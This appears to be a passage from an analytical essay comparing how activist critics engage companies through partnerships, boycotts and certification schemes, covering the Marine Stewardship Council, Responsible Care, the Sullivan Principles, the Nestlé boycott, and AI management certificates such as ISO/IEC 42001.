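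They compared groups that had collaborated with the oil and gas industry before the spill with groups that had confronted it. *Bad Company*, a summary from Pontikes's university, UC Davis, puts the sample at 500 organisations and reports that collaborating groups lost 61% of their contributions on average. Donations to the confrontational groups rose slightly. The spill was a surprise, so neither kind of group could have changed its tactics in advance, which makes the comparison more convincing than most. But the two kinds of group may have had different donors, some of whom would have reacted strongly to any oil spill.

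Donors withdrew from groups that had worked with BP and also from those that had partnered with other oil and gas companies. A group could have chosen the safest company in the industry, supervised it well and still lost much of its income because of a competitor's accident. This risk gives critics a reason to be cautious about an industry but little reason to look for the best company in it.

McDonnell and colleagues found that after the spill, environmental groups became less willing to form partnerships with companies in any industry, including those unrelated to oil. That is hard to explain as a judgement about particular companies. The groups had learned how much they could lose in a partnership, so a company seeking one in 2011 had to overcome a fear that its own conduct had not caused.

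### Patents after protests and after partnerships

Counting protests cannot show whether a company has improved. In *How Social Movements Catalyze Firm Innovation*, Odziemkowska and Zhu (2025) came closer to measuring improvement by counting climate technology patents. They found that attacks by campaigners made companies innovate more, while partnerships made their innovations more unusual.

Companies that attract campaigners may be more inventive to begin with. For each company that had faced an attack or formed a partnership, Odziemkowska and Zhu therefore found similar companies that had done neither. According to *Friend or Foe*, an early draft of their study, they sorted companies into bands by size, press attention, environmental record, research spending and past dealings with environmental groups, then compared companies within the same band. They counted patent applications in air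 pollution and global warming, renewable energy, and energy conservation. They classed a patent as novel if it combined technical categories that no earlier American patent had combined.

The published numbers may differ from the draft's, which were as follows:

| Event | Change in the company's climate patents the following year |
|---|---|
| One attack on the company | 7% more patents |
| One attack on another company in its industry | 4% more patents |
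| One partnership on the company's internal practices | 12% more novel patents, with no statistically significant rise in the total |

The evidence for a difference between the two tactics is weaker than it looks. In one of the draft's models, an attack and a partnership each raised the total number of patents by about 12%. The researchers could be confident only about the attack's effect, because partnerships were rarer and their effect was harder to estimate. The results are consistent with pressure producing more innovation than cooperation, but also with the two producing about the same amount.

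Attacks had an effect only on issues that mattered to the company's business, and the effect was strongest where campaigners relied on lawsuits, regulators and shareholder resolutions. Católica Lisbon gives the example of Chevron, which faced lawsuits and protests from Greenpeace in 2009 and went from an average of 18 green patents a year to 30 in 2010. Some of that increase probably came from research already under way, since a year is a short time to invent anything. Across the whole sample, however, the draft's estimates grew when Odziemkowska and Zhu allowed two or three years for an effect. Managers of research departments told the two researchers that they watched activists for early signs of what customers would want, according to Rotman Insights Hub's *When opposites attract*.

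Partnerships seem to work by bringing in knowledge that the company lacks. An executive who took part in the McDonald's project recalled that the company's packaging researchers had mostly made small improvements, and that working with EDF led to more inventive ideas. Walmart began working with EDF on solar power in 2007 and later applied for several renewable energy patents, including one for a solar heating system.

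### Cover or improvement?

Campaigners may protest less against a company because it has fixed the problem, or because somebody they trust has told them that it will, which can give the company cover without a real improvement. Odziemkowska and McDonnell's results suggest that trust plays a large part, since the size of the effect depended on who the partner was. But a confrontational group may also bargain harder and get the company to change more. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to track emissions or legal violations at the same companies as well as protests.

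In her dissertation, Odziemkowska described companies as indirectly co-opting the wider movement through their partners. This fairly describes the company's aim and the silence that follows. It would be co-optation in the sociologist Gamson's sense only if the company had also withheld the changes campaigners wanted, which a count of protests does not measure.

The patents are the best sign of improvement in these studies, because a company that only wanted an endorsement would not need to patent technology in fields that are new to it. But patents do not prove that a company changed its conduct, since it can own an invention and never use it.

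Odziemkowska and Zhu also found that when a partnership followed an attack, both had weaker effects on innovation. They suggest that such companies may be seeking legitimacy and be less interested in learning. Although this result comes from a supplementary analysis, it is important because more than 85% of the companies with partnerships in the dissertation's sample had faced an attack first. The two samples are not identical, and an earlier attack may have concerned a different issue from the later partnership. Still, partnerships may usually begin in the circumstances in which companies seem to learn least from them.

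If attacks do stimulate innovation, a partnership that leads other groups to stop protesting also removes some of the pressure on the company to innovate, and its more novel patents may or may not make up for the loss. Competitors would also be under less pressure, because they had been treating attacks on the company as a warning to themselves.

All four studies measure what happens to the company or the critic, and they contain little about the company's rivals. The 4% rise in patents is the only estimate of a change at competing firms, and it follows attacks. Odziemkowska and Zhu give no matching figure for competitors of a company that forms a partnership, so the studies don't directly show whether partnerships raise standards across an industry. *Sleeping with the Enemy* offers some indirect support for the idea. In it, Odziemkowska cites research by Forrest Briscoe, Abhinav Gupta and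 Mark Anner (2015) as evidence that other firms are most likely to copy a change when the first company made it voluntarily and on the basis of evidence, as McDonald's could say of its paper wrapping. But rivals cannot copy a patented invention as freely as they copied Greenfreeze.

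## WWF, Unilever and the Marine Stewardship Council, with the record of other certification schemes

A certification scheme is open to any company that applies, unlike a partnership with one company. It has a written standard and an auditor who decides which companies or products meet it. In 1996 the World Wide Fund for Nature (WWF), a conservation charity, and Unilever, then the world's largest buyer of frozen fish, agreed to create such a scheme for fishing, the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC). By March 2026, MSC-certified fisheries caught 18.4% of the world's wild marine fish, according to MSC's *Progress and Partnership in Sustainable Seafood* (2026).

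### Why the founders let go

In 1992 the cod fishery on Canada's Grand Banks collapsed, and 35,000 fishers and plant workers lost their jobs, according to MSC's *Our History*. The collapse brought WWF and Unilever together. Unilever wanted a long-term supply of fish, while WWF was frustrated with governments, MSC staff explain in *The MSC experience* (Agnew, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2014).

Michael Sutton, who directed WWF's campaign on endangered seas, set out the plan in *New hope for marine fisheries*. "Where industry and the market lead, governments will likely follow," he wrote. Unilever pledged to buy only certified fish by 2005 and to stop processing fish oil from Europe's industrial fisheries. The supermarket chain Sainsbury's quickly agreed to phase out such oil in 120 product lines.

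Other environmental groups heavily criticised WWF for joining forces with Unilever, according to IMD's *Marine Stewardship Council (A)* (2000). Supporters of small-scale fishers debated for eighteen months whether the scheme had anything to offer these fishers, in articles that ICSF (2021) has collected.

WWF and Unilever had always intended the MSC to be independent, and in 1999 it cut its ties to both. Unilever's competitors would have been unlikely to advertise a label that Unilever controlled, and fisheries might have suspected their biggest customer of writing the rules in its own favor. Some years later, however, The Ecologist's *Behind the eco labels* reported that both founders had left the board but Unilever was still giving the MSC money.

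WWF and Unilever modelled the MSC on the Forest Stewardship Council, whose members elect its board, but the MSC's trustees are nominated. Ponte (2012), in *The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) and the Making of a Market*, cites the argument that WWF had found the forestry scheme too slow for business and wanted something more efficient. He thinks the MSC's structure helped it grow quickly but favoured the fishing industries and retailers of rich countries.

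### The auditor, the objector and the fee

The MSC standard has three principles. The fish stock must be healthy or recovering, the fishery must limit its damage to the rest of the ecosystem, and an effective management system must be in place. Under the method the MSC introduced in 2008, auditors scored a fishery on 31 indicators. The fishery needed at least 60 points out of 100 on every indicator and an average of at least 80 on each principle. A fishery with a few scores between 60 and 80 could use the label if it agreed to raise them to 80 within five years. Auditors return every year to check progress, and reassess the whole fishery every five years.

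Accredited firms, not the MSC, carry out these audits. The fishery chooses the firm and usually pays it between $15,000 and $120,000, according to *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications* (Christian, Ainley and colleagues, 2013). A firm that approves a fishery can also expect to earn fees from the annual audits. Christian and colleagues argue that auditors therefore have a reason to score generously, and that fisheries prefer firms likely to approve them.

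Anyone who disagreed with an approval had 15 days to object and pay a fee of about $8,000, down from $15,000. The MSC then picked an adjudicator, typically a lawyer, from its own list. The objector had to show a serious procedural irregularity and a score so unreasonable that "no reasonable certification body could have reached such a decision". Even when an objection succeeded, the auditor made the final decision on whether to certify.

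Christian and colleagues counted 19 formal objections in the MSC's first 15 years, only one of which stopped a certification. That objection came from Marine Scotland, a government body rather than a campaign group, which complained that the Faroe Islands had walked out of international talks and set their own catch limits for mackerel. A Danish conservation society withdrew its objection to a mussel fishery because of the cost. Fisheries certified despite an objection made up 12% of certified fisheries but 35% of the certified catch.

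Most objections should fail if auditors usually judge correctly, so the low success rate does not prove that the auditors were lenient. Christian worked for the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, which had lost two of the 19 cases. The legal test is better evidence of leniency, because adjudicators decide whether a score was defensible, not whether it was right. In the Pacific hake case, objectors pointed to a new scientific assessment that rated the stock at greater risk than earlier ones had. The adjudicator ruled that the auditor could leave it out because it had appeared during the audit.

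The MSC gets most of its income from fees for the use of its label. Companies that use the label pay 0.5% of the wholesale value of the fish, according to Saving Seafood's *Leaked WWF report levels harsh criticism of MSC* (2016). These fees supplied 7% of the MSC's budget in 2006, about half in 2011, and 93% of its £36.9 million income in 2025–26. Because of these fees, the MSC doesn't depend on Unilever or any other single company, but it also earns more when large fisheries join. *Seafood Stewardship in Crisis* (2010) urged the MSC to remove that potential incentive. Separate auditors limit the conflict of interest but don't end it, because the MSC writes the standard they apply.

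WWF has continued to criticise the scheme it helped to create. Its branches objected to the certification of New Zealand hoki in 2006 and Danish plaice in 2011, and a WWF fishing programme objected to that of Suriname shrimp, also in 2011. All three objections failed. The leaked WWF report of 2016 described "troubling, systemic flaws" in the scheme and growing circumstantial evidence that the fee compromised the MSC's impartiality. In March 2018 WWF publicly called for reform, as The Maritime Executive's *WWF* (2018) reported. MSC (2018) replied that auditors weigh all the evidence and that a disputed decision is not necessarily wrong. The founders had given up control of the MSC, which made the label acceptable to Unilever's rivals but left WWF without the power to correct the scheme.

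### How the label spread

For several years the label hardly spread. According to Ponte, certified fisheries supplied less than 1% of the world's edible wild fish in 2004. That February, Brown (2004) disclosed in *Green fisheries in crisis* that reviewers had told the MSC's funders in confidence that the scheme lacked credibility and would collapse without drastic reform.

Commitments from large buyers then improved the MSC's prospects. In 2006 Walmart announced that it would sell only certified wild fish by 2011, and within months the catering and distribution companies Compass and Sysco made similar but less ambitious promises. Every retailer in the Netherlands followed in 2007. The MSC also standardised its assessments, which made them quicker. Of the 97 certifications Ponte found in July 2011, 58 were less than two years old. A certificate gave fisheries access to these buyers and sometimes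 a better price. Fishermen in one American albacore tuna fishery received 32% more after it was certified in 2007.

Unilever's competitors therefore adopted the practice, though mostly because their own customers required it. Even a fishery with no concern for its reputation had to consider the risk of losing Walmart as a customer. This pressure worked more like a law than like a race to the top among fishing companies.

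Growth by weight has recently stalled. The number of fisheries taking part, including those still under assessment, suspended or in an improvement programme, rose from 738 to 789 in the year to March 2026. But their share of the world's catch fell to 19.5%, from the 20.6% reported a year earlier in the MSC's *Global appetite for sustainable seafood remains high*. The MSC's chief executive had suggested a target of one third by 2030.

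The fisheries that stay outside MSC certification are often the ones with the most to improve. *Inclusivity Enrollment and Success in Marine Stewardship Council MSC Seafood Sustainability Certification* (2025), a University of Washington study, found that good existing governance and abundant fish in the region were among the best predictors of which fisheries enrol. Both make the standard cheaper to meet. Many fisheries in poorer countries have neither, and would have to pay for science and enforcement that a Norwegian or Alaskan fleet gets from its government.

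### Healthier stocks, but healthier beforehand

Fisheries scientists usually judge a stock against the size at which it can supply the largest catch year after year (the maximum sustainable yield). Gutiérrez, Valencia and colleagues (2012) compared 45 certified stocks with 179 uncertified ones in *Eco-Label Conveys Reliable Information on Fish Stock Health to Seafood Consumers*. They found 74% of the certified stocks above that size, against 44% of the uncertified ones. Over the previous ten years, the certified stocks had grown by about 45% on average and the uncertified ones by 9%.

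A 2019 correction by Gutiérrez, Valencia and colleagues made clear that six of the 22 researchers were MSC employees. The strongest reason for caution, however, is that in their own data the two groups of stocks had begun to diverge in the 1980s, well before the MSC certified anything. The label identified well-run fisheries, which is useful to shoppers, but the comparison cannot show that certification made them well run.

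By the earlier arithmetic, the MSC looked like a fairly careful critic. Fisheries can ask for a confidential pre-assessment before a public audit, and of the 447 that had done so, auditors advised 55% not to proceed. Of 25 stocks with data from the fisheries advised not to proceed, only 16% were above the target size. But because the process is confidential, shoppers cannot learn which fisheries these were.

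*Evaluation and legal assessment of certified seafood* (Froese and Proelss, 2012) reported the harshest figures. Of the MSC stocks for which it found data, 31% were overfished and still being fished too heavily. The paper also examined whether certification helped depleted stocks recover. Of the twelve stocks that were below the target size when certified, six later grew, two barely changed and four shrank.

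The argument that followed was mostly about the definition of "overfished". Froese and Proelss called a stock overfished if it was below the size that gives the maximum sustainable yield. In a 2013 rebuttal, Agnew, Gutiérrez and colleagues objected that this was not the accepted international meaning. Many agencies use the word only when a stock falls below about half that size, where it may fail to replace itself. Froese and Proelss answered, in *A response to the rebuttal of Agnew et al*, that even in the MSC's own sample of 45 stocks, 27% were "depleted" as the MSC defined the term. The result for Pacific hake depended on the target used. Gutiérrez and colleagues put the stock 75% above target in 2010, while Christian and colleagues, who used a target of 40% of the unfished population, put it below.

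A shopper should probably side with the MSC in this dispute. Froese and Proelss did too, in a way, concluding that buying certified fish was still reasonable because healthy, moderately fished stocks were three to four times as common among certified seafood as among the rest. Later, in *Wild-caught fish populations targeted by MSC-certified fisheries have higher relative abundance*, researchers from the MSC and the University of Washington also found a difference: 9% of MSC stocks were below the danger limit in 2018, compared with 26% to 33% of others. They describe this as an association, not an effect of the certificate.

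*Comparing voluntary and government-mandated management measures for meeting sustainable fishing targets* (Melnychuk and colleagues, 2025) is the best attempt to separate the effects of certification from those of government regulation. It followed nearly 300 fish populations over time and found that government measures, above all emergency plans to rebuild a stock, changed the state of the fish much more than certification did. The finding is more believable because it is unfavourable to the MSC, where Melnychuk is principal scientist. Stocks did grow after auditors suspended a certificate or attached conditions to it. But fishing pressure did not fall at the same time, so in Evidensia's *Voluntary market-driven approaches in fisheries management*, Melnychuk calls the link difficult to interpret.

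In Melnychuk's data, strong government management usually came before certification, whereas Sutton had expected governments to follow the market. Certified fisheries have occasionally influenced governments too, by lobbying for stricter rules. Some individual improvements are also large. Trawlers in British Columbia cut the amount of coral and sponge they bring up by almost 90%, though that figure comes from the MSC and the fishery worked on the problem with environmental groups. Certification may do most to reduce damage to the seabed and to other species, which none of the comparisons of fish stocks measures.

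### Responsible Care and the Karachi fire

The chemical industry created Responsible Care in response to the loss of public trust after the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The American trade association required its members to sign codes of conduct on pollution and safety. In its first decade the programme had no outside auditors, and the association did not expel companies that fell short of the codes.

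Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the emissions that American factories must report to the government. They found no evidence that it had sped up improvement, and members were cleaning up more slowly than comparable companies outside. They concluded that without sanctions such a scheme attracts companies that want its reputation and lets them avoid the work. Members and non-members may have differed in ways the data missed, but if the programme had been raising standards, its members should at least have kept pace with other companies.

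In August 2012 an outside auditor, the Italian firm RINA, certified the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi under SA8000, a labour standard that covers health and safety. About three weeks later, on 11 September, a fire killed more than 250 people there. Many could not get out because windows were barred and exits were locked. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but that does not excuse the audit for passing a building people could not escape from.

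Outsiders can catch a bad fishery audit more easily than a bad factory audit. Government scientists estimate the size of most large commercial stocks whether or not anyone applies for a label, and they usually publish the results, so an auditor who passed a collapsing fishery would be contradicting a public document. In Karachi, hardly anyone outside the factory could see whether the doors opened, and a buyer in Europe had only the certificate to go on. The factory's paying for its own audit doesn't explain the difference, because fisheries pay for theirs too and the MSC's label still provides real information about fish stocks.

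Public data alone are not enough, however. King and Lenox could measure chemical pollution because factories had to report it, yet the trade association did not use those reports to remove its worst members. The MSC's auditors, by contrast, do withdraw the label. They suspended the Iberian sardine fishery in January 2012 after its stock fell below the limit, and 39 fisheries were under suspension in March 2026. The record favours schemes in which someone independent measures the result and a company loses its certificate if the result is bad. A separate source of money for the auditor would also help, but none of these schemes had one, so the size of the benefit cannot be judged from them.

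### What an AI certificate covers

The best-known certificate in AI is for ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard that two international standards bodies published in December 2023. To get it, a company must adopt an AI policy, name the people responsible for it, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside firm checks that these procedures exist and that staff follow them. The company chooses and pays that firm, and proposes which of its products and departments the certificate will cover.

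The certificate does not mean that a developer's models are safe, because the standard sets no minimum score on a safety test and no limit on what a model may be capable of. It has a counterpart to the MSC's principle on management but none to its principle on the state of fish stocks. A developer could in principle follow the standard's procedures faithfully, release a dangerous model and remain certified. Frontier safety policies, the developers' own rules for severe risks, deal with that danger more directly, but they are not certified standards.

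Amazon's cloud business announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024, and Google's cloud business obtained one around the end of that year. Anthropic announced its own in January 2025, and Microsoft followed in March with one for its 365 Copilot assistant. This order gives little support to the idea that a safety-minded developer went first and prompted its rivals to follow. All four sell to large organisations whose purchasing departments already ask for similar data security certificates. Demand from big customers, which spread the fish label after 2006, is therefore the more likely cause, and it didn't require an outside critic to favour one developer.

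ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the firms that audit AI management systems, including the competence of their staff. It should make careless audits rarer, but it does not change what auditors examine.

AIUC-1, a standard from a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, goes further by requiring testers to attack the product itself as well as review the paperwork. It applies to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The start-up links the certificate to insurance. The insurer has a reason to want strict tests because it pays when an agent causes a loss it has covered. But like the fishery auditors, it earns nothing from customers it turns away. Insurance can also only give a company a reason to prevent losses that somebody can price and claim for, such as a leaked customer file or a wrong refund. The severe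 risks that worry many of the developers' critics are much harder to insure.

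## Churches and companies before AI: General Motors in South Africa and the Nestlé boycott

Churches have moral standing, they own shares, and their members can stop buying a product, though they can offer a company little of the technical knowledge that EDF brought to McDonald's. Long before the Vatican dealt with AI companies, American churches and ministers used these advantages in two campaigns with nearly opposite designs. In one, a Baptist minister joined the board of General Motors and wrote a code of conduct for American companies in South Africa. In the other, churches boycotted Nestlé over its marketing of infant formula while a United Methodist task force held talks with the company.

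### Sullivan's code for companies under apartheid

In 1958 Leon Sullivan helped bring together 400 black ministers in Philadelphia. They asked employers to hire black people for professional and managerial jobs, and urged their congregations to boycott companies that refused. According to *Sullivan Principles* in the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia, General Motors made him the first black director of a major American corporation in 1971. At his first shareholder meeting he spoke against the rest of the board on South Africa, where the apartheid system kept white people in power.

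Sullivan initially wanted General Motors and other American companies to leave South Africa. By 1975 he had persuaded none of them, The Harvard Crimson reported, and he changed tactics. In *Die Sullivan Principles (1977)*, the historian Benjamin Möckel dates the signing of Sullivan's statement of principles to 1 March 1977. The twelve signatories included General Motors, Ford, IBM, Mobil and Citibank.

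The statement had six points. Companies were to end segregation in eating, comfort and work facilities, employ everyone fairly, and give equal pay for equal or comparable work. They were also to train black and other non-white workers for better jobs, promote more of them to management, and improve employees' housing, schooling, transport and health care. Sullivan later wrote that he had compromised to win acceptance. The original text contained no demand that companies recognise black trade unions. He added one in 1984, along with a seventh principle that companies work to eliminate unjust laws and customs.

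The code was open to every American company, so Sullivan did not favour General Motors over Ford. By 1983 some 146 companies had signed and spent more than $78 million on the code's aims, according to the Heritage Foundation's *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles*. The encyclopedia gives the number of signatories in 1987 as 125. Some had probably left South Africa by then, though the two counts may not cover the same companies.

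The *Sullivan Principles*, as reproduced by Quellen zur Geschichte der Menschenrechte, required signatories to report their progress every six months in a standard format. Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm, rated all of them once a year. Each company paid between $1,200 and $8,400 a year towards the programme, depending on its worldwide sales, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Sullivan Principles* (1986). The companies therefore paid for the ratings, as fisheries pay for MSC audits, but they could not choose a lenient auditor.

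Some companies disliked the results. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained that companies had spent more than $100,000 on in-house paperwork only to receive a "questionable failing grade", and that others had stopped reporting. This complaint is some evidence that the ratings were more than a formality. But the auditor also depended on a long questionnaire that the companies filled in themselves.

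### Did the code help companies stay?

Many opponents of apartheid wanted American companies to leave South Africa, and some called Sullivan a "sellout". In *Black Power in the Boardroom*, Levy (2019) considers that label too narrow. The critics had grounds for complaint, because none of the code's first six principles limited sales to the government or called for companies to oppose the apartheid laws. A company that integrated its canteen still paid taxes to the state, and its black workers still could not vote. The code also covered only the signatories' own employees, a small part of the country's black workforce.

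A good rating gave a company something to show shareholders and students who wanted it to withdraw from South Africa. *Have Faith in Business* (2023), a history of Nestlé's dealings with churches, cites research by business historians indicating that multinationals signed the Sullivan Principles to avoid disinvestment.

Sullivan's defenders could reply that the code attacked segregation in the places American companies controlled. A black worker who became a supervisor was better off whether or not apartheid fell. This defence assumes that, without the code, the companies would have stayed and treated their workers worse. That was reasonable in 1977, since Sullivan had spent years unsuccessfully asking companies to leave. The assumption weakened in the mid-1980s, when disinvestment became a serious possibility. The $78 million is evidence that the companies made an effort, but it doesn't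 measure how many workers gained from it.

According to Boston University's *The Sullivan Principles*, campaigners who wanted investors to sell their shares in companies operating in South Africa also used the code, targeting companies that did not follow it. A company could therefore lose its protection by refusing to sign the code or by neglecting it after signing.

In May 1985 Sullivan said he would call on all American companies to leave South Africa if apartheid had not ended within two years. Critics who work with companies rarely say in advance what would make them give up on their own programme. Apartheid was still in place in 1987, and he called for withdrawal and an international boycott. By his test the code had failed, though the test was whether the South African government had ended apartheid, not how companies treated their workers. His 1987 call came too late to influence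 General Motors, which had announced in October 1986 that it would sell its South African business.

### The churches turn to Nestlé

Manufacturers promoted infant formula in poor countries, where many mothers had only dirty water to mix it with, or diluted it to make it last. UNICEF estimated that illnesses associated with bottle feeding killed a million infants a year (Clarkson, *The Taming of Nestle*, 1984). Critics objected most to how companies sold formula, which included giving out free samples and dressing saleswomen in nurses' uniforms.

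Church investors started with American manufacturers. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, which coordinates religious shareholders, bought shares in Abbott, and in 1976 the company agreed to change its marketing. That year the Sisters of the Precious Blood, an order of nuns with shares in Bristol-Myers, sued the company for misleading shareholders about its sales methods. They lost, but Bristol-Myers settled after they appealed. Its vice-chairman later said the company had banned consumer advertising and stopped using free samples and "milk nurses". These details come from the campaigners' own history, *The Build Up to the Nestlé Boycott*, by the World Alliance for Breastfeeding Action.

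Nestlé, which had 40% to 50% of the market in developing countries, refused to meet its critics. When a Swiss group published the pamphlet "Nestlé Kills Babies", the company sued and won, but the court fined the group only 300 Swiss francs and warned Nestlé to reconsider its marketing. On 4 July 1977, the Infant Formula Action Coalition (INFACT) began a boycott of Nestlé's products in the United States. A Presbyterian general assembly approved the boycott in 1978 (The Presbyterian Outlook, 2013), and the National Council of Churches endorsed it that November, according to EBSCO.

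The campaign led to a US Senate hearing, then an international meeting and, in May 1981, the World Health Organization's International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes. The code bans advertising to the public, free samples for mothers and promotion in hospitals. It also sets rules for labels and allows manufacturers to donate formula only for babies who need it. Governments approved it by 118 votes to one, with the United States voting against. The code is not legally binding, but manufacturers are supposed to follow it whether or not their governments turn it into law.

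### Nestlé looks for moderate critics

Nestlé had been talking to church leaders in Switzerland since 1974. *Have Faith in Business* describes how it and other Swiss multinationals set up a dialogue with the heads of the main churches, partly to isolate radical groups from mainstream Christians. The church leaders had reason to accept because their members disagreed about politics. Some preached liberation theology, which held that Christians had to side with the oppressed, while others wanted the church to stay out of politics. The talks helped to move religious debate away from reforming the economic system and towards smaller ethical problems that companies could handle themselves. Religious shareholders also got a hearing at Nestlé's annual meetings, but the company left most of their demands unanswered, which comes close to co-optation in Gamson's sense.

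Nestlé hired Rafael Pagan in 1981 to deal with the American boycott. *Nestle Pressures Notre Dame Students* (Bartimole, 1982) quotes an off-the-record speech in which he told other corporate publicists that Nestlé had to "strip the activists of the moral authority" they drew from religious organisations. Pagan also wrote to pastors and priests that more and more religious bodies were giving the issue the study it deserved, implying that they were reconsidering their support for the boycott. Bartimole reported that no group had left the boycott at the time.

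But American church leaders demanded concrete responses to the new code, according to World Alliance for Breastfeeding Action's *Taking on Goliath*, and Nestlé began to announce changes. In March 1982 it told its managers to follow the code in countries that had not passed their own. Frantz (1982), an executive at Nestlé's American subsidiary Stouffer, sent organisations the news and asked them to repeal their boycott resolutions. He enclosed a press release describing how church leaders had examined Nestlé's internal documents. But in May UNICEF's director wrote to Pagan of "serious misgivings" about Nestlé's interpretation of the code, Multinational Monitor (1982) reported.

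That same month Nestlé created an audit commission to investigate complaints that it was breaking the code. Edmund Muskie, a former senator and secretary of state, chaired it, and its members included scientists and clergy. The Christian magazine Sojourners objected in *Nestle Boycott* that Nestlé paid for all of the commission's work and that Nestlé's publicists released its findings. Even so, the commission asked for extensive changes to the marketing instructions Nestlé gave its staff, and the revised instructions were better. Muskie praised the company at a press conference on 14 October 1982. That day INFACT announced that it had found 30 violations by Nestlé's staff in eight countries, according to Multinational Monitor's *Nestle Claiming New Reforms* (1982).

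The United Methodist task force on infant formula was working in the same months. Muskie's files, now at Bates College, contain its July 1982 report and its October recommendations to the church, which suggests that the commission followed its views closely. Methodists did not all take the same position. UM News' *United Methodists join boycott of Taco Bell* lists the denomination among those that joined the Nestlé boycott, and a Nestlé executive later recalled that "most of the Methodists" had left it before the settlement.

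### What the boycott added to the talks

By 1983 the boycott was losing members. The Church of the Brethren left. The American Federation of Teachers also left, after a resolution stating that Nestlé's new instructions had "corrected the abuses" (AFT has published the text). In October Nestlé announced that it had beaten the activists and that the boycott was over.

The 87 organisations that remained acknowledged Nestlé's progress and reduced their demands to four. They wanted Nestlé to limit free supplies to babies who needed them, stop giving health workers personal gifts, correct misleading leaflets, and print warnings on its labels about the dangers of bottle feeding. INFACT also tried a new tactic, recruiting 450 volunteers in Boston. In three months they collected signatures from 60,000 people willing to give up Taster's Choice, Nestlé's instant coffee, and they pressed supermarkets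 to stop selling it.

A few days before the four demands became public, INFACT's chairman, Douglas Johnson, happened to meet the Nestlé executive Neils Christiansen on a train and explained the demands to him. Twelve secret meetings followed, and UNICEF helped settle what the code meant. On 25 January 1984 the two sides signed an agreement covering all four demands, and the boycott committee suspended the boycott.

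Johnson and Christiansen disagreed about the reason. Christiansen credited UNICEF and the churches that had left the boycott, and said the boycott had had no visible effect on Nestlé's sales. Johnson credited the boycott, along with the campaigners' readiness to acknowledge progress. Clarkson, a former adviser to INFACT, pointed to Nestlé's plan to raise the American share of its worldwide sales from 18% to 30% by 1982. The share was only 19% in 1983, though factors other than the boycott could explain the shortfall.

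The order of events is better evidence than what either man said afterwards. By late 1983 Nestlé had satisfied its more moderate critics and declared the dispute over, but it then made further concessions to the groups that had refused to leave the boycott. If every church had accepted the 1982 instructions, Nestlé would have had little reason to negotiate over labels and gifts that winter.

The churches that left the boycott also helped, because they showed Nestlé that at least some critics would respond if it changed its policy. A company that expects the same boycott whatever it does has no reason to give way. But the churches had not planned this division of labour. Nestlé hoped the talks would break up the boycott, and for much of 1983 it seemed to be succeeding.

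### Two codes, two kinds of pressure

Sullivan also had a written code and held his talks with companies under pressure from other campaigners. But no rating under a code for companies that stayed in South Africa could satisfy campaigners who wanted them to leave. The Nestlé boycotters wanted Nestlé to follow the World Health Organization's code, so the company could end the campaign by complying. Each time it offered a partial change, they could compare the offer with the code and name what was missing.

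It also helped that manufacturers and campaigners had both taken part in negotiating the code, and that governments had voted on it. When Nestlé interpreted the code in its own favour, UNICEF could object with more authority than a boycott organiser, and in 1984 both sides agreed to let UNICEF settle disputed points. Muskie's commission had to judge Nestlé against the same code, although the campaigners accused the commission of accepting some lax interpretations. Sullivan had no comparable outside body. He made his principles stricter, but companies that disliked the new demands could argue that he was changing the terms.

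Someone still had to check compliance with a code drafted by others. INFACT sent people to hospitals, clinics and homes in several countries to see whether Nestlé's staff followed the company's instructions, and reported violations to the press. Without those visits, the churches would have had to rely on documents that Nestlé chose to show them.

### Free formula for hospitals

On 4 October 1984 the boycott committee ended the boycott, believing it was over for good. The committee and Nestlé had still not agreed which babies needed free formula in hospital, and they left governments to define this with advice from the World Health Organization. Nestlé agreed that mothers should no longer go home from hospital with packs of formula, but said that one manufacturer could not end the practice alone. This argument suited Nestlé, but it had some merit, because a company that stopped giving hospitals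 formula could lose those mothers to a competitor that continued.

In 1986 the World Health Assembly passed a resolution against free supplies of infant formula. Monitors found that Nestlé was still providing them, and INFACT's successor, Action for Corporate Accountability, gave the company until 4 October 1988 to stop, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nestle Warned of New Boycott Over Formula*. When the date arrived, the group called for a new boycott and extended it to a competitor, American Home Products. Both companies rejected the accusations, the Los Angeles Times' *Group Urges Renewal of Nestle Boycott* reported. The campaigners were now targeting more than one company to try to change a practice that the whole industry shared.

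### The five questions

Sullivan could criticise the companies and abandon his own code, and he did both in public. As a director of General Motors, he shared responsibility for the company, so he was not fully an outside critic of it. The United Methodists could also criticise Nestlé and leave the talks. Muskie's commission had the weakest position because Nestlé had created and paid for it.

Many of General Motors' competitors signed Sullivan's code, and the threat of disinvestment gave them a strong reason to. In the formula industry, Abbott and Bristol-Myers had changed some practices before Nestlé, so Nestlé was partly catching up. Yet by the end of the boycott, its former opponents were praising it as an example. The boycott committee commended Nestlé for "taking the leadership role" in following the code, in a joint statement of January 1984 included in Wedgeworth and Frantz's correspondence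 (1984). The United Church of Canada (1984) also called it the industry leader in compliance.

According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nestle boycott leaders wind up their action*, Johnson expected Nestlé's example to leave competitors with no excuse, and INFACT announced that it would campaign against them next. Phyllis Gabriel of the Interfaith Center said in 1984 that the three American manufacturers were "giving lip service" to the code but had made no firm commitments. They also feared becoming "the next Nestle", so the threat of a boycott may have influenced them more than Nestlé's example did. Decades later, in *The letter to breastmilk substitutes BMS company CEOs*, the Access to Nutrition Initiative was still asking every manufacturer to take steps towards compliance.

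Conduct is harder to judge than policy in both cases. Before ending the boycott in 1984, the committee reviewed a survey of ten countries and concluded that Nestlé was acting in good faith but not yet fully complying. Companies can also weaken their policies later. In 2010 Nestlé revised its rules to allow advertising of milk for children over one year old under the same brand name as its infant formula, according to a British Methodist report that Baby Milk Action quotes. The British Methodists had decided in 2005 not to rule out investing in Nestlé. Their advisory committee found, in a statement the Methodist Church published, that the company responded to both "campaign pressure and investor dialogue".

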